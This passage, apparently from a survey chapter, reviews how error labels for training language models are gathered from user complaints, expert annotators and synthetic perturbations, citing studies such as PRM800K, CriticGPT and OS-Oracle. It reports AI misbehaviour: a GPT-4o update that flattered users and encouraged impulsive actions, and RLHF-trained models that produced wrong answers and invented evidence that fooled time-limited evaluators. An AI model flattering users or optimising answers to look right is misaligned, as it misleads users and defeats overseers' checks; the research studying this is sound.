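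| Answers and revising model | Resolved without complaint | Resolved with complaint | Judge preferred revision made with complaint: all cases | Same, decisive cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, large model | 70% | 89% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Real, small model | 26% | 53% | 35.0% | 54.0% |
| Damaged, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| Damaged, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 51.2% | 80.8% |

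The decisive cases are those where, according to the check, only the revision made with the complaint resolved the issue. A perfect judge would always choose that revision, but the model judge often chose the other one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that it favored better style over corrected content. They also found that a model judges less accurately on problems it could not fix without help.

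The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks, because the check that selected the decisive cases was unreliable there. Human reviewers agreed with it at a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers. Across the four real conditions in the table, about 60% of revisions passed. If the reviewers and the model each passed about that share, they would agree on 52% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on only about 64%. The check also covered whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favors the revision whose writer had read it.

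For the large model, the judge preferred the revision made with the complaint in 32.5% of all real cases and 34.0% of the decisive ones. Picking the "decisive" cases at random would have given roughly the same result, so it is hard to tell whether the judge overlooked real repairs or many of the repairs were not real. With the damaged answers, where the check was much more reliable, the figure doubled from 27.2% of all cases to 54.6% of the decisive ones. This is better evidence that a strong judge misses many repairs, though the complaints in that test were always justified and included the fix. A complaint that only marked the answer as wrong, as a thumbs-down does, raised the share of repaired answers by about 3 to 10 percentage points, compared with 9 to 32 for one that included the fix.

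Before revising the real answers, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected personal preferences. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not an error for other users. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to all users asking the same question, and a human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of its classifications. Liu and colleagues did not apply this filter. They suggest that the WildBench results were poor because training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when the instructions are already clear. Leaving personal preferences in the training data would make this problem worse.

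The two papers can both be largely right, because a complaint can help a model fix the answer it is about even if thousands of mixed complaints make poor general training data. Flawed judges may also have hidden some of the benefit in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but they cannot easily explain the whole pattern, since GPT-4 scored both benchmarks and complaints helped on one. Nobody has settled the question by training on filtered complaints and having people grade the results.

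### Complaints about correct refusals

Filtering out personal preferences still leaves another kind of bad label. When a model properly refuses a dangerous request, the user may complain, and a simple extraction program will record the refusal as an error. Praise can cause the opposite mistake, in which an improper answer is recorded as a good one. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and in the examples they read, users praised the model for answering improper requests. In the LMSYS data, some users seemed to use praise to encourage the model to go further.

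To train a reward model from WildChat, Peng and colleagues used a model to sort user reactions into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They recovered about 12,000 positive examples from neutral messages that closely resembled praise for a nearby answer, then discarded the remaining neutral cases. They also filtered out unjustified complaints. A complaint did not count against an answer if a model judged that the answer was a refusal and the request was harmful.

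The resulting dataset has about 186,000 answers with labels y from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction). The reward model learns the probability that an answer exceeds each level, and its score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. This lets the developer train on single labeled answers without assembling preference pairs.

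The refusal filter corrected only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset, but it had a large effect. In tests, the smaller of two reward models ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time with the filter and 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, however, the filtered model ranked a helpful answer above a refusal only 72.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% without the filter, a drop that Peng and colleagues don't discuss. The unfiltered model had learned to rank refusals low in general, and the filter seems to have overcorrected slightly.

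Some labels in this dataset don't reflect a user's opinion. The sorting instructions told the model to rely on strong evidence in the user's message, but when the message was unclear, they also let it grade the answer itself and label it positive or negative. The data were still useful for training reward models. The larger reward model scored 69.7% on a difficult test that penalizes preferences for superficial style, while the best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 62.8%. However, most of the conventional models beat the larger model on another standard test. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users also produced better reward models. Red-team collections, which often depend on a small group of prolific attackers, rarely offer that variety.

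### Errors that users do not report

Filtering can remove bad complaints but cannot recover the ones users never made. To estimate how many are missing, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations using summaries of signs that several models had detected in each one. It labeled 62,557 as containing a failure. Users gave a clear sign of the problem in 12% of these and no overt sign in 79%, and the other 9% were mixed.

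Many of the users had no chance to complain within the conversation, because 63% of all conversations contained only one user message. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. That is probably a better estimate of how often users stay silent when they continue, though it also depends on which responses a model labels as failures. The labels from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed well (kappa 0.84), but two models can make the same mistakes.

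Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop in failures is informative, but the invisibility is mostly a result of the design, because no user replied to the new answers or could have complained about them.

Silent failures differ in kind from visible ones. A common type is a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence and the user accepts. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users often have expertise and can run the code. Even there, subtle bugs can go unreported, such as a security hole in code that runs without crashing. A dataset of complaints will therefore contain many errors that users can check for themselves.

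Some users notice a problem but leave little sign of it in the conversation. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, studied 107 conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tested whether a program could identify those answers from the user's next message. Measured by average precision across all levels of recall, GPT-5.1 scored about 26% and the best methods about 33%, while random guessing would score 17.8%. Showing GPT-5.1 the answer as well as the user's message lowered its score to about 20%, partly because it misclassified ordinary changes of topic as dissatisfaction. Comparing the message with the user's previous one helped some other methods. For example, one user who had asked for an Instagram bio for a shop replied only "SHORTER", which is easier to recognize as a complaint next to the longer original request. The dataset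 is small, but the results suggest that better extraction from logs cannot recover all user dissatisfaction.

### Errors that users reward

Users may also like an error. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

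OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, which may have contributed to the sycophancy along with the feedback buttons, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

A similar pattern appeared at Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that the most common way of distorting beliefs was to validate what the user already thought. The Decoder reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average, although this reversed in some cases. A developer who treats approval as a sign of quality will label these conversations as good examples, and may label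 an honest answer that disappoints the user as a bad one.

Treating a thumbs-down as a lead to investigate is therefore safer than treating a thumbs-up as proof that an answer was good. Using the same ratings for both training and testing is especially risky. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users and compared it with the existing model, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn approval would probably do well on that test, and users did seem to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage.

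User feedback helped convince OpenAI of the problem within two days of the full release. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

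## Expert annotation: paying specialists to find or insert errors

Paid specialists can catch mistakes that users overlook or even reward, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. Developers hire them to mark the errors in a model's real output, which yields examples of natural errors, or to insert an error into a good output, which yields examples of constructed ones.

### Step labels in PRM800K

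PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, is an early large example of finding errors, and researchers still reuse it. It holds about 800,000 labels on single steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions one step per line, and labelers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress toward the solution. All remaining steps are negative, so a negative step may be false, unreasonable or too hard to check.

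In an invented example, a solution correctly reaches 5x = 6x − 14 and then states that x = 7. The labeler marks the x = 7 step as negative and stops, so any later steps stay unlabeled. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to limit the work, because a person who judges a whole solution has to find its first mistake anyway. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them toward its method. To get the job, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

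The researchers also had to decide which solutions were worth labeling. In a first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, people spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, and 85.1% of the solutions ended correctly. For the second phase, the researchers trained a reward model on the labels collected so far and had it score new solutions:

score = P(step 1 is correct) × P(step 2 is correct) × ... × P(last step is correct)

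They then gave labelers the highest-scoring solutions with a wrong final answer, so each contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds. The share of solutions that ended correctly fell to 13.2%, but the share of correct steps rose from 58.6% to 74.1%, probably because a convincing wrong solution is correct for several steps before its first mistake.

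In a simulation that replaced the human labelers with a large reward model, this kind of selection achieved the same result with about 2.6 times less data. But labelers rarely saw solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, because the selection favored wrong final answers. In the selection formula, m was close to zero for these errors.

PRM800K records where a mistake is but not what kind it is. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the negative steps into mathematical errors and inconsistencies. When the model found no error in a step that a person had marked negative, the researchers dropped the step. This removes some human labeling mistakes, but it also removes errors that the person caught and the model missed, which are the most useful examples for training a detector.

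### Expert labels for proofs

Newer datasets use harder problems, many of which ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent Olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They hired 52 annotators, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, and the longest took up to four hours. The project took more than 500 hours and produced 1,860 labeled steps.

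The annotators marked 780 of these steps as wrong, but there are fewer separate mistakes, because under the project's rules a step that relies on an earlier mistake is also wrong, even if its own logic is fine. If a solution says that 1 + 1 = 3 and then correctly adds 5 to get 8, both steps count as errors. The project also needed a rule for proofs that leave out a case, since they may have no particular step to mark as wrong.

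For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end, because the first error is often trivial and the proof may fail because of a later one. The experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation, and suggested corrections for both. These labels give a developer more information than the position of the first mistake, but producing them requires reading past the point where a PRM800K labeler would have stopped.

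These differences make merging datasets risky. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench, an older test, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* suggests that this explains most of its model's poor result on ProcessBench, but does not test the idea. Experts can also disagree when they follow the same rules. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions and then discussed their disagreements.

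Without a final answer, researchers also need another way to choose what the experts read. Kong and colleagues had a model check each proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. They measured this with entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of checks that accept the proof. If four of eight checks accept it, H is 1, the highest possible value. If all eight give the same verdict, H is 0 and the experts are unlikely to see the proof. An error that fools the model every time is therefore filtered out along with the easy cases. Lightman and colleagues could find such errors because the wrong final answer gave them away.

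In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), experts examined 150 proofs that had passed all eight of a model's checks and 150 that had passed seven. They found substantive errors in 7.5% of the first group and 30.2% of the second. However, 42.3% of all the proofs had passed every check, and only 7.8% had passed exactly seven. Flawed proofs that passed every check therefore make up about 3.2% of the whole collection, compared with 2.4% for those that passed seven. A team with little money would naturally review only the proofs that passed seven, and would miss the larger number of flawed proofs that passed all eight.

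Choosing doubtful proofs also produces a sample with too few correct ones. When Kong and colleagues added such proofs to the training data for their own checking model, it rejected more invalid proofs (79.8%, up from 72.1%) but accepted fewer valid ones (56.8%, down from 66.1%). They then used the experts' suggested corrections to repair about 1,200 flawed proofs and added the repaired versions as positive examples. After this, the model accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones.

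### Labeling with a model's help

Expert annotators increasingly work with language models. Pandit and colleagues let their annotators use them "strictly as assistive aids", alongside the internet and mathematical software. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, models draft some annotations, and five PhD-level experts must inspect each draft before accepting it.

One risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that reviewers may confirm a model's label because it is plausible, even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoids this by showing the model's label only after the annotator has made a first judgment. The model still found some examples that the annotators had overlooked.

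Experts may also notice a model's mistake without correcting the label. *EduPanel* (2026), which presents an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors in the system's ratings and asked experts to review them. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% for correct ratings. A developer who stores only the final rating would lose many of the errors the experts caught, so it makes sense to record their objections too.

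Help from a model may also narrow the range of errors in a dataset. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a critic model's comments as a first draft of their code review. The contractors often kept or deleted comments but less often added new ones. Deleting was valuable because critics invent problems. The combined reviews contained fewer false or trivial complaints than the critic's own and were much more thorough than those of people working alone. But if reviewers mostly accept or reject suggestions, the labels will mainly cover errors that the critic can already find.

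### Inserting bugs to train CriticGPT

For the second job, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to damage code that ChatGPT had written. A contractor edited the code to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had just found it during a review. They also ran a critic on the damaged code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. If c is the chance that the critic finds a bug on one try, and the tries are independent, then

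chance that the bug passes = 1 − c³

A bug that the critic finds half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing, and a bug that it finds 90% of the time has about a 27% chance. The rule therefore mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds. The researchers did not enforce it strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot for both the research team and the critics. The researchers also replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors later had to get their bugs past an early version of CriticGPT.

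The same contractor then ranked four reviews of the damaged code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT. The edits might leave an obvious trace, so a critic could learn to recognize tampering instead of bugs. To check for this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell damaged code from undamaged code. Small classifiers struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace.

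The researchers tested the critics on two sets of bugs:

| | Detected bugs | Inserted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | ChatGPT made them in ordinary tasks | Contractors added them to ChatGPT's code |
| Selection | A rater had given the code a low score and described a clear problem | Contractors tried to get them past a critic |
| Difficulty for people | Usually easier | Usually harder |
| Severity | Lower on average | Higher on average |
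| Main weakness as a test | Leaves out natural bugs that raters missed | Differs from the mix of bugs that models make |

Neither set represents the natural bugs that nobody has noticed, which a developer would most like a critic to find. The inserted bugs may be closer to those unnoticed bugs in difficulty, but we can't tell from these two sets whether they are similar in kind.

Inserted bugs still helped with training, since critics trained without them did worse even on the natural bugs. This comparison used GPT-4 to imitate the human ratings, so it is weaker evidence than the study's main results. If those critics did worse because contractors disagreed when they had no known bug to check against, inserted bugs helped largely because contractors knew where they were, and a natural bug with a reliable description might work as well.

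CriticGPT also picked up the biases of its training data. According to McAleese and colleagues, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. On natural bugs, it was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because it was more cautious and had received less training. It still had better precision and recall on these bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Skill at finding inserted bugs therefore carried over to natural ones, but less well for the rarely inserted types.

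### What paid reviewers miss

The contractors in this study had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around fifty minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: people wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes did not know the software library, and some of the bugs were hard. The first reason suggests that part of the gap comes from effort rather than ability. The researchers also think some people could outperform the models, but these contractors were typical of those who produced ChatGPT's training data.

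Most of the "flawless" answers that McAleese and colleagues rechecked did not involve code, so missed errors are not limited to programming. Reviewers found serious problems four times as often in answers the critic had flagged as in answers they rechecked without its help. Part of this difference comes from the critic's choice of which answers to flag, so it does not measure how much the critic's comments improved the reviewers' judgment.

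Labelers can write a good explanation for a label they never chose, so the explanations that developers often request as a quality check can miss bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 paid online participants to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. Experts might do better, since the participants were not specialists and could no longer compare the two answers side by side. But explanations for swapped answers were as long as those for real choices and took about as much time to write, so neither length nor writing time would have exposed the swaps.

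Careful annotators mostly disagree about close cases. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) had four people with at least a master's degree compare replies from AI tutors. The annotators agreed perfectly on 22 pairs with a large difference in estimated quality (kappa of 1.0), but less on 64 closer pairs (kappa of 0.62). Wu's experiments suggest that labeling mistakes do the most damage on close pairs. When he reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, a small reward model's preference changed in 40% of cases, compared with 23% when he reversed the clearest 30%. Standard accuracy tests may not reveal such damage. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

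### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Reviewers' mistakes can also change which errors a model makes. If reviewers approve a wrong answer because it looks right, training on their approval encourages more answers like it. Training reduces only the errors that reviewers notice.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) barely improved models' accuracy but made their mistakes harder to catch. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long text and ten to judge a program. On the questions about texts, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

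In a pilot study, evaluators usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for first. When answering questions about texts, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

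A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the texts so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the texts at all, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When they repeated one of the two experiments with the full texts, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

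Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the other text experiment, retrain the programming model or run a new study with human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem, because the code had truncated roughly a third of the prompts. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the study is still good evidence that people with little time can be fooled by answers optimized to look right, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such answers. Developers can remove much of the incentive to bluff by giving the model enough information to be right and letting reviewers check its answers against the same information.

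### Errors beyond the expert's own knowledge

More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognize an error. McAleese and colleagues encountered this when they sampled ChatGPT many times on difficult competition problems and collected pairs of programs, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running the code. They did worse on harder problems, and comments from a critic did not help significantly. The official tests could supply the right label here, but many tasks have no such tests.

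A contractor who inserts an error into one line of a program has to understand that line and its effects, but does not have to find an unknown bug in the rest. However, contractors can insert only errors they understand, so they are unlikely to write anything like a model's own mistakes when those depend on mathematics or software they have never studied.

Models can fill only part of this gap. In Kong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it also gave reasons that matched the experts' analysis in only 55.1% of cases. Most of the invalid proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument, although it made relatively few such errors in its own proofs. A model that can write a better proof than a specialist may therefore still judge other proofs unreliably.

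Proof-checking software can label a proof without anyone having to follow the argument. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, the program either accepts or rejects each proof. People still have to confirm that the formal version means the same as the original, so the *FormalTCS* experts compare each formal theorem with its source. A rejection can also be misleading. In one of *LeanPRM*'s examples, a step was mathematically sound, but its Lean translation referred to a known result in a form that the software did not accept. The automatic procedure labeled the step as a misapplied theorem, and someone would need to know both the mathematics and Lean to see that the label is wrong.

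## Synthetic perturbations: errors made by damaging correct answers

A program can insert errors far more cheaply than a contractor can. A perturbation is a small edit, made by a fixed rule, that turns a correct output into an error. The rule might be to replace one number with another or to add the word "not".

Applying such a rule takes no understanding of the text, which is the main difference from having a language model write a wrong answer. For *FormalRx* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 read mathematical statements, identified which types of error could apply to each, and wrote a faulty version for each applicable type. A model can change the meaning in subtle ways that a rule can't easily capture. But it may not make the error it was asked for, so *FormalRx* used a second model to check and relabel the results.

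### Rules for text, code and arithmetic

The rules for text are simple. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) used them to train a program that checks summaries against their sources. One rule swaps a pronoun for another of the same kind, so "his" can become "her" but not "she". Another adds or removes a "not" after a randomly chosen auxiliary verb such as "has". The researchers also duplicated and deleted random words in both true and false statements, so that the checker would learn to ignore clumsy writing.

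*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) uses three kinds of bug that a program can insert into code. The program can replace a variable with another available at that point, replace an operator such as "<" with "<=", or swap two of a function's inputs.

The best rules for arithmetic imitate known mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes a rule for carrying errors that finds a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10 and swaps one total for the other. In 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, the leftmost column adds up to 9. Treating it as 10 gives 106,252, a mistake a person might make.

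### Known labels and a large supply

According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), researchers insert errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, and vary between models. A program can insert as many errors as the developer wants, in any proportions. He et al. trained on 147,409 functions with an inserted variable error but could find only 626 real ones to train on. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) uses the position of each edit to label the exact words that make a summary false.

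These labels assume that the original answer was correct and that the edit made it wrong. The second assumption often fails in code. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, give an example in which one tool produced 19 altered versions of a function and another produced 68, but tests confirmed only 6 of the 19 and 1 of the 68 as bugs. Those tools use trained models to choose their edits, but edits made by fixed rules can also leave the code correct, for instance by replacing a variable with another that always holds the same value. An unconfirmed version isn't safe to label as correct either, because the tests may have missed the bug.

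Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, change one step in a chain of logical reasoning and check the label with a symbolic prover, a program that works out what follows from given facts. They discard the altered chain if the step's new conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. They also recompute every later step from the false conclusion. Otherwise, the next step might contradict the error, and a model could learn to look for contradictions instead of bad inferences.

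### Teaching a model to correct itself

*Synthetic Error Injection* tested whether a model can learn from inserted errors to notice and fix its own mistakes. Developers usually use reinforcement learning for this, which takes a lot of computing power. The researchers borrowed an idea from self-driving cars that needs less. A driving model trained only on correct driving gradually drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane, because it had little guidance on how to get back. Its developers solved this by artificially shifting the camera during training and teaching the model to steer back.

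The researchers tried this with written reasoning on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which each step fills a cell that has only one possible number. They trained two versions each of three small models (Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2), one on only correct solutions and the other on a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors. Each error took up three steps: the wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct step.

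During training, a model predicts each word of a text, and a number called the loss measures how bad its predictions are. The researchers left the wrong steps out of the loss, so the model could read them but was not trained to produce them.

The researchers based the errors on mistakes that models had made after training on correct solutions. They wrote six rules for introducing errors into multiplication solutions. Half of the errors in addition steps were carrying errors, and the rest changed one or two digits or added a small random number. To test the rules, they collected 100 solutions in which each model had made a real mistake and applied the rules 10,000 times at the step where the mistake occurred. The exact mistake came up at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3.

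Even so, training on errors helped little. Accuracy in multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points. In Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but not at all for gemma-3.

To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and had the error-trained models continue them. They counted an error as recognized if the model's next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right.

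| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognized | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | Recognized | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognized | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The real errors came from the versions trained on correct solutions, so they were close to the tested models' own errors but not exactly the same.

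### Why covering the right errors was not enough

The coverage test was generous. If the rules produce a certain mistake with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tries is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This is already 95% when p is 0.0003, so a mistake could count as covered even if the rules almost never produced it. But rarity cannot fully explain why the model corrected only 40% of real errors. For about 70% of Qwen2.5's multiplication mistakes, the rules had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact mistake.

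The researchers argue that a model's real errors depend on their context. A rule puts errors in random places, including many where the model would not have gone wrong. Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the multiplication problems after training on correct solutions, so a random error usually falls on a step the model can do. The model may recognize the error just because the number differs from the one it would have written. With a real error, the wrong number is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so that comparison doesn't reveal the error.

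Recalculating may then produce the same wrong number. Qwen2.5 repeated its original mistake in 25% of the multiplication errors it failed to correct. The researchers suggest that a model may learn to check a step without learning to use the check to compute the step differently.

They also considered whether checking a multiplication step is just as hard as doing it. A Sudoku move is much easier to check than to find, but recognition fell there too, from 94% to 8%. This result is weaker evidence about coverage because the researchers measured coverage only for multiplication. The drop may partly reflect Sudoku mistakes that their rules rarely or never produced.

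The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and both tasks were toy problems. Two experiments with somewhat larger models had similar results, although neither used fixed rules. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers that began off-topic, admitted the mistake and then answered properly. The model tried to correct itself more often but did not succeed more often. The researchers interfered with its internal activity throughout the test, which may have limited any improvement. In a small pilot with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) used corrections verified by a program. The models became better at predicting the corrections but did not reliably recover from errors.

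### Inserting errors earlier in training

The same format can work if a model is trained on it from the start. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial school math problems. Each solution calculates one quantity after another, and the most common mistake is to start on a quantity before the values it depends on are known. A program inserted mistakes like this into the solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back".

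On the hardest problems in one set, a model trained on error-free solutions was right 78% of the time. A model trained on the same amount of text, but with a 50% chance of a false start at each step of the solutions, was right 94% of the time. It was unnecessary to leave the errors out of the training loss.

Adding the errors later was much less effective. When Ye and colleagues started with a model trained on error-free solutions and adjusted only a small share of its parameters, a common way to save money, accuracy barely improved and sometimes fell. Adjusting all the parameters worked, but it took as much text as the original training. The failure in *Synthetic Error Injection* may therefore be partly due to introducing errors too late and training on them too little. Ye and colleagues could also match inserted errors to real ones more easily, because they used problems designed to leave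 little room for other types of mistake.

Errors were easier to recognize than to correct, but the models' own errors were again difficult. A probe of a model's internal activity determined with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, but it detected a mistake the model had just made only about 60% of the time.

Ye and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that a program can apply without understanding the problem. It copies the beginning of a later step to an earlier place and marks it as a mistake. Some of these insertions are legitimate steps in a different order, so their labels are wrong. Accuracy on the same hard problems still reached 91% when the insertion rate was 20%. It fell to 61% at a rate of 50%, well below the result for error-free data, so controlling the proportion of errors is an advantage only if the developer tests which proportion works.

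### Bug detectors that need a few real bugs

Developers can also use perturbations to train a separate detector, which has to find errors but not fix them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) recommends using a separate detector because models are poor at noticing errors in their own reasoning as they write it.

By 2022, researchers had built bug detectors that scored above 90% on inserted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their warnings on real software were correct. Jingxuan He and colleagues reproduced this drop in two stages with a detector of variable errors. Replacing the inserted bugs in the test with real ones lowered recall by 56 percentage points and precision by 7. Adding a realistic amount of correct code then cut precision to 3%.

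The second drop happens because bugs are rare. In the main test, which had 336 buggy functions and 61,539 others, a detector trained only on inserted bugs found 35% of the bugs. Its precision was 3.4%, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the correct functions. With equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, the same rates would have given a precision of about 87%, so a developer who tests on a balanced set can easily miss this problem.

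He and colleagues' solution was to train in two phases. The detector first learned from a large, balanced set of inserted bugs. It then learned from a few hundred real bugs among a much larger number of correct functions. They compared this with several alternatives:

| Training data | Variable errors: precision | Variable errors: recall | Wrong operators: precision | Wrong operators: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
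| Inserted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both, mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Inserted bugs, then rare inserted bugs | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Inserted bugs, then rare real bugs | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

Training only on real bugs failed for variable errors because the detector learned to label everything correct. Mixing real and inserted bugs didn't work well either, since the inserted bugs vastly outnumbered the real ones. Making inserted bugs rare in the second phase of training raised precision but left recall very low. Replacing them with real bugs in that phase improved both precision and recall. The best detector still missed about 86% of the variable errors, so it was useful mainly because more of its warnings were correct.

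The set of real bugs also contained labeling errors. He et al. collected the bugs from changes that programmers had made to their code, and some of those changes only improved the style. They inspected 100 of the detector's warnings about operators in other software and found 6 bugs, 80 code quality issues and 14 false alarms.

### Inserted errors against a model's labels in OS-Oracle

Computer-using agents click and type on a user's behalf. Most public recordings of such tasks show people doing them correctly, so they contain few errors. When an agent fails, it is often hard to tell which step caused the failure. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore damaged correct recordings to train a critic that approves or rejects an agent's next action.

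They wrote rules for four types of failure they had observed in agents:

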